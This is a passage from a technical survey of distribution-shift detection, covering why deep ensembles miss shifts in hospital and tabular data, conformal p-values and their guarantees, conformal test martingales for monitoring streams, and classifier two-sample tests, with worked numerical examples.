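Here g(v) is the prediction that a network trained from a random start makes at node v. The "energy" of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between the predictions at linked nodes, and is unrelated to the detection score above. ρ is an upper limit on the expected energy, and E_min is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the training labels. λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. If the predictions are smooth and the graph is well connected, the networks' predictions can therefore differ very little, whether or not they are correct.

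The members had not converged to the same weights, and averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse predictions than a single member. This suggests that different weights were computing nearly the same function. As a result, the ensemble made confident errors on a dataset of traffic speeds. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, only slightly better than a single network's 2.51 and worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that made the same broad prediction for every road sensor.

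### Patient records and other tables

Results on tabular data are fewer and more mixed. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) report the most favourable one in *Shifts 2.0*. They predicted a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draft and the weather. The shifted data came from later periods and stronger winds. They replaced predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the remaining error fell.

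On this measure, where lower is better, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks scored 9.52 and a single one scored 10.97, an improvement of 13%. Squared error improved by only 5% to 6%, so the ensemble also seems to have ranked its errors better. But a single network with a distribution over its weights scored 9.57, almost the same as the ensemble. The test measures whether uncertainty tracks error, not whether it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

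Ensemble scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs much less well on hospital data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models, including ordinary deep ensembles, to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, with 588 features for each stay. The scores they tested included predictive entropy and mutual information.

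One experiment tested whether uncertainty was higher for a group of patients left out of training. The groups were defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission. Every method, including the ensembles, failed on nearly all of the groups. The exception was newborns, who differed from the other patients on more features than any other group did.

The ensembles also failed to detect values that a simple range check would catch. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, as a faulty device or a change of units might do. For most models, including the ordinary ensemble, AUROC fell as the values became more extreme and ended far below the 50% of random guessing, because the models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

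The piecewise linear structure of these networks may explain this. Once a feature is large enough, a network's raw output changes in proportion to it. Suppose three members multiply a feature by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other features contribute nothing. When the feature equals 1, the members predict probabilities of death of 0.55, 0.57 and 0.60, which are all uncertain predictions. When it equals 100, the raw outputs are 20, 30 and 40, and all three probabilities are practically 1, so the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty or disagreement. A member with a negative multiplier would clearly disagree, predicting survival with near certainty. But if a feature predicts death in the training data, its multiplier is likely to have the same sign in every member.

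Anchored ensembles were an exception to this pattern, as their AUROC did not collapse on the scaled features. In these ensembles, training pulls each member's weights towards a different random point, which tends to keep the members different from one another. The anchored ensemble was slightly worse at the original task of predicting death, with an AUROC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.847 for both the ordinary ensemble and a single network.

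Other detectors avoid some of these failures. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on eICU and a newer version of MIMIC. These included density methods, which estimate how common an input is in the source data, and distance methods, which compare it with known inputs, but not deep ensembles. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct source records, reached AUROCs of 96.5% and 99.8% when the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. Scores based only on a classifier's confidence sometimes did worse than chance on the same kind of task.

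*In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) uses one pretrained model to estimate how unusual a row is relative to a set of source rows, without training a new model for each table.

No detector separated the groups well in the harder cases. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues split eICU patients by ethnicity, the autoencoder's AUROC was 55%, and the best density method reached 61%. When they split patients by age, every method was close to chance. The groups' measurements overlap so much that a single record provides little evidence of which group it came from, whether the detector is an ensemble or another method.

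A batch can contain enough evidence to detect a shift even when a single record does not. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 55% corresponds to a maximum gap of about 0.07 between their cumulative distribution functions. With a very large source sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a batch of nearly 400 patients for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level.

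## How conformal calibration turns a score into a test

Whether a predictive entropy of 0.4 is unusually high depends on the classifier. It may be higher than any value on source data if the classifier is nearly certain about every source input, but below average if the classifier has a harder task. The same is true of energy, mutual information and other scores, so a detector needs a rule for deciding when a score is too high. Conformal calibration provides one by ranking the new score among the scores of held-out source data.

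### The p-value and its proof

Let higher scores mean less familiar inputs. The tester computes scores s₁ to s_m for m held-out source inputs, the calibration data, and then the score s of a new input. The conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{m+1}$$

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as a new input's score, p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, and a test at the 5% level flags the input. This test flags exactly the inputs that score above the fifth-highest of the 99 calibration scores, which is therefore the alarm threshold.

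The guarantee requires the m + 1 scores to be exchangeable when the new input is unshifted, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from P satisfy this. The proof has three steps:

1. Put all m + 1 scores in one list and give each score a count: the number of scores in the list, including itself, that are at least as high. The p-value is the new score's count divided by m + 1.
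2. Sort the list from highest to lowest. The score in position j has a count of at least j, so at most ⌊α(m + 1)⌋ scores can have a count of α(m + 1) or less. (The brackets mean rounding down.)
3. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be in any position. Therefore

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{\lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model. In a shift test, exchangeability is the null hypothesis, and a shifted input violates it. Contaminated or unrepresentative calibration data violate it too, even if the new input comes from P.

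With m calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). If m is 19, no p-value can fall below 0.05, so a test at the 1% level would never flag anything. A test at that level needs at least 99 scores.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits false alarms but does not guarantee power. For example, a random score unrelated to the input produces valid p-values but flags only 5% of shifted inputs, the same share as unshifted ones.

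Calibration also leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, apart from ties, so it cannot make a score better at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a score with an AUROC of 88%, like the five-network ensemble's on photographs, detects about half of the unfamiliar inputs. Under the same assumptions, a score with an AUROC of 55%, like the autoencoder's on patients split by ethnicity, detects about 7%. The ordinary ensembles that Ulmer and colleagues tested were more confident about corrupted hospital records than about real ones, so the corrupted records would tend to get high p-values.

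### The average calibration set and the one in hand

The bound of α applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. But a hospital calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every patient, so its own false-alarm rate depends on which calibration scores it drew.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of that rate. Let ℓ = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋, so that the threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score. For a continuous score, the share of P that lies above a random calibration score is uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of m such shares, which follows a Beta distribution:

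$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; m+1-\ell)$$

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate averages 5% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 8% for about 9% of them. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. The standard deviation relative to α is roughly proportional to 1/√(mα), where m is the number of calibration scores, so a 1% threshold needs about five times as many scores as a 5% threshold for the same relative precision.

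In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around the nominal 10% roughly as expected from the Beta distribution.

Bates and colleagues also construct p-values with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most α at every level α simultaneously. They get this by raising the ordinary p-values, which makes the test less likely to detect real outliers. With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 0.1, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, about 0.001, to 0.0046.

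### Testing many inputs separately

A hospital that tests 1,000 unshifted patient records at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. If staff have to review every flagged record, they may care more about the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged records that are unshifted. When no records are flagged, that share counts as zero.

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

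$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{n}$$

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

To flag a single input among 1,000 at level 0.1, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration scores. For ten inputs, the limit rises to 0.001, which requires only 999. With 999 scores, the procedure therefore flags either no inputs or at least ten, no matter how unusual any single input is.

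The p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of two unshifted inputs have a correlation of 1/(m + 2). They also prove that this is a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below α, on average over calibration sets.

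With a particular calibration set, the false discovery rate (FDR) can exceed its target. Bates and colleagues tested an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, on seven tabular datasets with a target FDR of 20%. They used a variant of the procedure that also estimates how many inputs are unshifted. On the handwritten digits dataset, the average FDR was 20.2%, but it was at least 26.6% in the worst tenth of the training and calibration sets. The adjusted p-values lowered that 26.6% to 17.3%, but they also reduced the average share of outliers detected from 42% to 10%.

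### One verdict on a batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can also test a whole batch by raising an alarm whenever it flags at least one input. If no input is shifted, every flagged input is a false discovery, so the FDR equals the probability of an alarm. But this test needs at least one small p-value, and a mild shift that affects the whole batch may not produce any.

Fisher's combination test adds up weak evidence instead. Its statistic is

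$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

For independent, uniform p-values, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Suppose all 20 inputs in a batch have a p-value of 0.2. None is remarkable on its own, but T is 64.4, which gives a combined p-value below 0.01.

Conformal p-values with a shared calibration set break this test. The correlation between any two is tiny, but a batch has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and together they multiply the variance of T by about 1 + n/m. Bates and colleagues derive the resulting false-alarm rate for large samples:

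$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \to 1-\Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+n/m}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With 50 inputs and 1,000 calibration scores, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, which is harmless. The rate rises to 12% with equal numbers of inputs and calibration scores, and to 20.5% with three times as many inputs as calibration scores. In that last case, one in ten calibration sets gives a false-alarm rate of about 72% or more.

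The remedy is to rescale T so that it has the right variance while keeping its mean at 2n. With r = √(1 + n/m), the corrected statistic is

$$T' = \frac{T + 2n(r-1)}{r}$$

Bates and colleagues prove that comparing T′ with the original chi-square threshold gives the correct average false-alarm rate in large samples. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also avoids the problem, and so does setting the threshold from unshifted batches if there is enough source data.

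Testing inputs in batches can greatly increase power. Bates and colleagues simulated batches of ten inputs, made half the inputs outliers in a tenth of the batches, and combined each batch's p-values with Fisher's test. They followed this design as closely as possible on real data. The table gives the average percentage of outliers, or of batches containing outliers, that they detected. The target FDR was 20% for single inputs and a stricter 10% for batches.

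| Dataset | Single inputs, ordinary p-values | Single inputs, adjusted p-values | Batches, ordinary p-values | Batches, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 67.9 | 61.1 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 41.7 | 9.6 | 96.8 | 81.4 |
| Mammography | 17.6 | 5.9 | 59.9 | 33.4 |
| ALOI (features of object images) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

On ALOI the isolation forest detected almost nothing, even in batches, although its p-values were as valid as on the other datasets.

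A batch test may be too strict if a few odd inputs are acceptable. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that wants to buy X-ray images from other hospitals and will tolerate some unsuitable ones. One of their tests counts the p-values above a cutoff such as 0.5. About half of the suitable images should have p-values above this cutoff. If the hospital tolerates 10% unsuitable images, and all of those have low p-values, about 45% of the batch, or 9 images out of 20, should still be above it. If the p-values were independent, the probability of 4 or fewer would be about 2%, so such a low count is evidence that the contamination exceeds 10%. Vejling and colleagues' exact formula accounts for the dependence between p-values.

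### Benchmarks with a safety margin

The AUROC of an OOD detector also depends on a finite sample of source data. Novello and colleagues recalculated published comparisons to account for this. They used Bates and colleagues' adjustment to replace the measured false positive rate at each threshold with an upper bound, then computed the area under the new curve. With δ = 0.01, they can be 99% confident that the new curve doesn't underestimate the false positive rate at any threshold.

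They applied the correction to 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a collection of image benchmarks. The source data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, each tested against similar ("near") and very different ("far") images. AUROC fell by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. For near images on CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7% and the energy detector from 86.9% to 85.9%. The best detector stayed the same in all six comparisons.

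Novello and colleagues point out that a loss of one point matters in a field where new detectors often lead by a fraction of a point. However, the correction does not show that such small leads are due to chance, because two detectors tested on the same images share much of the sampling error, and their difference can be more precise than either AUROC. The correction also covers only the source images, so it does not measure how well the detector would perform on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

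The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, because many of its test sets are much smaller. A margin of one or two points on a large image benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the margin a small hospital dataset would need.

### Monitoring a stream

Repeated tests on a stream of inputs eventually cause false alarms, even if each test is valid. A conformal test martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. It treats the evidence against exchangeability as the wealth of a gambler:

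1. Start with wealth M₀ = 1.
2. Before input t arrives, choose a betting function f_t that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The choice may depend on earlier p-values.
3. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, to get a p-value p_t.
4. Multiply the wealth by f_t(p_t), and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.

Under exchangeability, these p-values are uniform and independent. They are independent because the rank of the latest score gives no information about the order of the earlier ones, whereas p-values computed from a fixed calibration set are dependent. Every bet therefore multiplies the gambler's money by an expected factor of 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

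Suppose the gambler reaches a wealth of 1/α with probability r and stops there. The expected final wealth is then at least r/α. Fair bets cannot raise it above the initial 1, so r, the false-alarm probability, is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a version for deterministic p-values and betting functions that never increase with p.

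The function f(p) = 1.5 − p is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 0.6, and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4. If every p-value after a shift were 0.1, the wealth would grow from 1 to over 100 in 14 inputs, crossing the alarm threshold for α = 0.01. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats a sustained run of small p-values as a sign of a structural change rather than a single anomaly.

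A bet has to match the way the shift changes the p-values. If a shift pushes half of them towards 0 and half towards 1, their mean stays at 0.5 and a straight-line bet loses money. *Betting on Moments* (2026) uses polynomial bets that can profit from changes in the variance or skewness of the p-values. No bet helps if the p-values remain uniform after the shift, and *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the change is drastic and the score is the best possible one for the original distribution.

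The martingale can also miss a shift because shifted inputs enter the pool of earlier scores, which makes later shifted inputs look ordinary. If the shift is present from the start, the stream is exchangeable and the martingale has nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a change in class frequencies that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Even when some unshifted data came first, the martingale detected the change in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

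*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues that ranks every new score against a fixed reference set. Because the reference set is a sample, each bet includes a penalty that covers the sampling error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the error bound, a bet gains only when the p-value is more than about 0.043 from 0.5 in the direction of the bet.

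The penalty steadily reduces wealth during long periods without a shift. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the earlier method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unshifted inputs. Their method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. On simulated data and distorted ImageNet photographs, it detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000 to 8,000 unshifted inputs. The method can monitor a classifier's entropy and needs no labels.

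All these guarantees assume a fixed scoring rule. If a deployed model keeps updating itself, its scores can drift even when the inputs stay the same. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far exchangeability can be trusted in that case.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

A standard martingale can raise an alarm for any lasting change, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by testing whether the model still works after an adjustment for covariate shift. It weights each calibration score in proportion to q(x)/p(x), where q(x) and p(x) are the densities of its input x in the target and source distributions. If younger patients have become twice as common, their calibration scores count double. A classifier trained to separate source from target inputs estimates the ratio.

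The weighted p-values are uniform if p(y | x) is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. An alarm therefore suggests a concept shift or a covariate shift too extreme for the adjustment. If a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, also detects a change, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift. Otherwise, it is probably a concept shift. In a later revision, Prinster and colleagues corrected their proof by adding an assumption about how the data may depend on the past, and they report that this does not affect the experiments.

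One experiment changed the mix of people in a medical-expenditure survey without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when the photographs were mildly or moderately brightened, but it did when 70% of them were severely brightened.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the martingales detect harmful concept shifts. The table gives the average number of observations between the shift and the alarm, for methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

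| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Direct tracking of errors, weighted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales detected shift more than three times as fast as direct tracking, a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that monitors how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value. The advantage of weighting is that it avoids unnecessary alarms, as it did not speed up detection.

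A monitor that runs for years may not need such a strict guarantee. Prinster and colleagues also tested a version that allows false alarms an average of at least 20,000 observations apart. It reduced the weighted martingale's delays to 102, 156 and 143 observations.

The main martingale in WATCH needs the true label of each new input, because its score measures the model's prediction error. Without labels, only the second martingale can run, and it reacts to harmless covariate shifts as well as harmful ones.

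## The classifier two-sample test (CTST)

A conformal test can detect a shift only if the shift changes the score that the test ranks, and the tester has to choose that score in advance. The classifier two-sample test (CTST) instead learns a score from the batch by training a domain classifier, g, to tell source inputs from target inputs.

### The five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the test for equal numbers of source and target inputs:

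1. Label the n source inputs 0 and the n target inputs 1.
2. Shuffle all 2n inputs together and split them into a training part and a held-out part of t inputs.
3. Train g on the training part to estimate the probability that an input came from the target.
4. Measure the share of held-out inputs for which g gives the correct label, counting any probability above 0.5 as an answer of "target".
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

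These labels record only where each input came from. The test does not need the class labels that f predicts, or f itself.

If P = Q, an input contains no information about its label. Each of g's predictions for a held-out input is therefore correct with probability ½, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with t trials and r = ½. This is true even if g is a poor classifier or has overfitted its training part. But the inputs in the fourth step must not have been used to train g, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs and label them all correctly even when there is no shift.

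The baseline of ½ also requires equal numbers of source and target inputs. With 950 source inputs and 50 target inputs, a classifier that always predicts "source" is right 95% of the time. The tester can discard the surplus source inputs or average the accuracies on source and target inputs. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses a statistic equivalent to that average.

### Power and the cost of splitting

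Suppose that g's true accuracy is ½ + e. A single answer then has variance (½ + e)(½ − e) = ¼ − e². For large t, the measured accuracy is approximately normal. Without a shift its mean is ½ and its standard deviation is 1/(2√t). With a shift its mean is ½ + e and its standard deviation is √((¼ − e²)/t). A one-sided test raises an alarm when the accuracy exceeds ½ + z/(2√t), where z is the normal quantile for 1 − α, or 1.645 at the 5% level. The probability of exceeding this threshold under the shift is the power:

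$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{e\sqrt{t} - z/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - e^2}}\right)$$

With 10 source and 10 target inputs, half of them held out, g has to classify at least 9 of the 10 held-out inputs correctly. Eight are not enough, because guessing gets 8 or more right with probability 0.055. If g's true accuracy is 70%, it gets 9 or more right only about 15% of the time. With 50 inputs from each distribution and half held out, g needs at least 32 correct answers out of 50, and the test's power at the same accuracy is about 86%.

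The formula gives 34% and 90% for these two cases. The 34% figure is too optimistic because the formula puts the threshold at 7.6 correct answers out of 10, so 8 would be enough. An accuracy of 70% is also a generous assumption for a classifier trained on only 10 inputs, unless the shift is obvious.

Inputs used for training can't be used for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for testing. Suppose the tester has 100 inputs and holds out 20 instead of 50. The threshold is then 15 correct out of 20, and g's accuracy has to rise from 70% to about 82% to keep the power at 86%.

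Simple classifiers are often good enough when the difference between the samples is large. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to compare machine-learning papers from different fields, such as neuroscience and deep learning. At a 1% significance level, with 138 to 394 test examples, the CTST detected the difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of fields. When both samples came from the same field, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

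Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) divided their data into five parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Every input contributes to the accuracy, but the answers are no longer independent, because each classifier has learned from inputs that the others are tested on. The binomial distribution is therefore only an approximation.

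Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, go further and use all of the data for both training and evaluation. They look for new particles by comparing collider data with a much larger reference sample. Their model partly fits chance fluctuations even when the data contain no new particles, so they compare its test statistic with values from data that follow the reference distribution. In their benchmarks, using all of the data was more sensitive than splitting it. The method sets its threshold from unshifted data, as Detectron does, instead of using the binomial threshold.

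### Differences the classifier cannot learn

The best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A trained classifier can fall far short of this optimum, so a CTST with an accuracy near 50% may have missed a large shift.

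Bischoff and colleagues showed this with data from a mixture of several bell curves and a single bell curve fitted to the same data. The best possible accuracy was 65%. A neural network reached only about 50% when it had too few samples or too few hidden units.

Too much flexibility can also hide a shift. Grosso and colleagues drew 50 points from a mixture of two normal distributions and tested them against a standard normal distribution by fitting alternative distributions to the points. The best-fitting single normal distribution was close to the standard one, and the p-value was 0.68. A mixture of two normal distributions gave a p-value of 0.05. A mixture of 15 failed to detect the difference because it can fit the noise in any sample of 50 points, shifted or not. Their method fits distributions rather than labels, but a domain classifier can likewise miss a pattern if it is too simple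 or learn noise if it is too flexible.

With enough data, the classifier has an advantage because it can learn which dimensions matter. In another experiment, Bischoff and colleagues shifted one dimension of normally distributed data by one standard deviation and left up to 999 others unchanged. With 10,000 samples, the classifier's accuracy consistently separated shifted from unshifted data, unlike the two other distances they tested.

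### Differences that do not matter to the deployed model

A CTST can also detect differences that have no effect on f. Suppose a hospital's new software records laboratory values to two decimal places instead of one. A domain classifier can separate old records from new ones by the last digit alone, even though f's predictions barely change.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem when they compared real photographs with images from generative models. Classifiers that worked on pixels reached near-perfect accuracy for every model, however good its images looked, because the generated images all contained faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers then replaced the pixels with features from a ResNet trained on natural photographs, which let the test rank the models.

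Small differences also add up across dimensions. Bischoff and colleagues shifted every dimension of a dataset by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, a classifier can tell shifted from unshifted samples with at most 55% accuracy in one dimension, 89% in 100 and over 99.9% in 1,000. High accuracy on images or long patient records may therefore reflect many tiny changes rather than one important one.

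Running the test on features that f computes makes it less sensitive to irrelevant detail. But the test cannot detect a change that harms f if those features don't capture it. A CTST on any representation tests whether the inputs differ, not whether f's predictions have become worse.

### Two applications

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a CTST to check whether self-driving cars had faced comparable traffic in different road tests. They kept the driving software fixed, converted each recorded traffic scenario into a short list of learned features, and trained a domain classifier on those features. The classifier distinguished different weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy and different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy.

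According to the power formula, the test needs about 55 held-out scenarios to detect the difference between regions with 80% power, and about 1,400 to detect the difference between weeks. A test on a batch of 50 would therefore usually miss the weekly change, but a test on a large fleet's data would almost always find it.

Lu and colleagues also used the classifier to locate the differences. They averaged its probabilities over groups of similar scenarios and looked for groups where the average was far from one half. Between weeks, they found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that slowed the cars. They then reweighted the scenarios in those groups to estimate how often passengers would have experienced an uncomfortable ride in the later weeks. The estimates differed from the measured values by 0.96% and 0.50%.

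*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a toolbox for detecting shifts that includes distance measures, classical tests such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, and a CTST with a logistic classifier.

### Using the classifier's confidence

Accuracy counts a correct answer with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with a probability of 0.99. Bischoff and colleagues describe statistics that take these probabilities into account. One is the average squared distance between g's probabilities and 0.5, and another compares the average logits (g's raw outputs) on the source and target inputs. Grosso and colleagues investigate another option, which is to apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to g's outputs on the two samples.

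The loss of power from using accuracy alone is limited. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) analyses how well a linear classifier detects a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. It finds that the accuracy test's power improves at the best possible rate, but may be worse than the best test's by a constant factor. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* likewise finds that tests using only a classifier's yes-or-no answers can achieve optimal or nearly optimal rates for several broader classes of distributions.

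The constant can still matter for a small batch. Suppose g's scores in the two samples are normally distributed with equal variance and slightly different means. To reach the same power as a test that compares mean scores, a test that counts correct answers needs about 1.57 times as many held-out inputs, while one that compares ranks needs only about 1.05 times as many.

### Thresholds from permutations

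Most of these statistics do not have a null distribution as simple as the binomial. A permutation test constructs one from the data:

1. Compute the statistic on the held-out inputs.
2. Shuffle the source and target labels among those inputs and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle R times.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by R + 1 to get the p-value.

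If P = Q, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the original statistic is equally likely to have any rank. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, note that a permutation test therefore controls false alarms for any sample size, provided that rearranging the samples doesn't change their joint distribution under the null hypothesis. The test can keep the same g for every shuffle, which takes little compute. It can also retrain g after each shuffle, which allows cross-validation but requires R extra rounds of training.

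The p-value has the same form as a conformal p-value and relies on the same exchangeability argument. However, the test ranks the statistic among values computed from relabelled versions of the same data, not from source data alone, so the tester cannot compute the threshold before the target batch arrives.

The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. On synthetic data, Lu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.012 for both a slight shift (53.1% accuracy) and a large one (64.9% accuracy). No shuffled value matched the original in either case, so only the accuracy showed which shift was larger.

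### Conformal C2ST

A domain classifier can rank inputs well even when its accuracy is barely above chance. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) uses the classifier's scores in a conformal test that depends only on their ranking.

In their introductory example, source and target inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.5, respectively. The best classifier labels inputs above 0.25 as "target" and is right 60% of the time. If a badly trained classifier puts the boundary at 2.25, it labels nearly every input "source" and its accuracy falls to 51%. Moving the boundary does not change how the inputs are ranked, so the AUROC stays at 0.64, meaning that a random target input ranks above a random source input 64% of the time.

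With 25 held-out inputs from each distribution, an accuracy test has a power of about one third with the best boundary and almost no power with the misplaced one. A test on ranks has a power of about one half with either boundary.

Bansal and colleagues split off data to train g, then compute a conformal p-value for each remaining target input by ranking its score among the scores of m source inputs that g has not seen. They break ties at random, which makes the p-value exactly uniform if P = Q. If Q differs from P and g ranks target inputs higher on the whole, the p-values tend to be small. For large m, their average is

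$$\mathbb{E}[p] = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$$

An AUROC of 64% gives an average p-value of 0.36 instead of 0.5. The evidence accumulates over the batch, so no single input needs a very small p-value.

The test has two versions. The "uniform" test draws a fresh set of m source inputs for every target input. This makes the p-values independent, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether they are uniform. The false-alarm guarantee holds for samples of any size, but 1,000 target inputs with m = 50 require 50,000 source inputs. Bansal and colleagues designed the test mainly to check generative models against simulators that can easily produce that much data. A hospital with a few thousand held-out records could run it only with small batches or a small m.

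The "multiple" test uses one calibration set for the whole batch, so it needs no more data than an ordinary CTST. The shared set makes the p-values dependent, and the test accounts for this in its standard error. With k source inputs and an average p-value of p̄, its statistic is

$$T = \frac{1/2 - \bar p}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{k}}$$

where σ̂ is an estimate of the standard deviation of √k p̄. T is approximately standard normal when P = Q, and a large positive value signals a shift. The false-alarm rate is correct only for large samples.

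Bansal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a weak classifier can harm the test. The ideal score is the density ratio p(x)/q(x), which g estimates with some error. If the root-mean-square error on target inputs is at most ε, the average p-value rises by at most a constant times ε^(2/3) for large m. This is because an error matters only if it reverses the order of two inputs. Reversing inputs with similar ratios loses little evidence, and inputs with very different ratios are rarely reversed because that takes a large error.

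The proof assumes that not too many inputs have nearly equal ratios. It also leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not give the power for a particular classifier. As with any conformal test, the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate if the ranking is no better than chance.

### Blurred, swirled and noisy photographs

Bansal and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 by comparing clean photographs with slightly corrupted ones. They blurred the images, swirled them around the centre, or added random noise to each pixel. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of only about 1/255 of the pixel brightness range. They trained g on 1,024 clean and 1,024 corrupted images, fitting only a small classifier on features from a fixed Inception network.

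Both conformal versions had higher power than the ordinary CTST for every corruption at every strength. They kept this advantage when the classifier g was deliberately weakened by moving its weights 95% of the way from their trained values to their random starting values.

These experiments isolate the benefit of ranking, because every test used the same classifier. They do not show how the tests perform on a batch of 10 or 50 images, since g learned from more than a thousand corrupted images. The corruptions were also so mild that an alarm would be weak evidence that a deployed classifier was failing.

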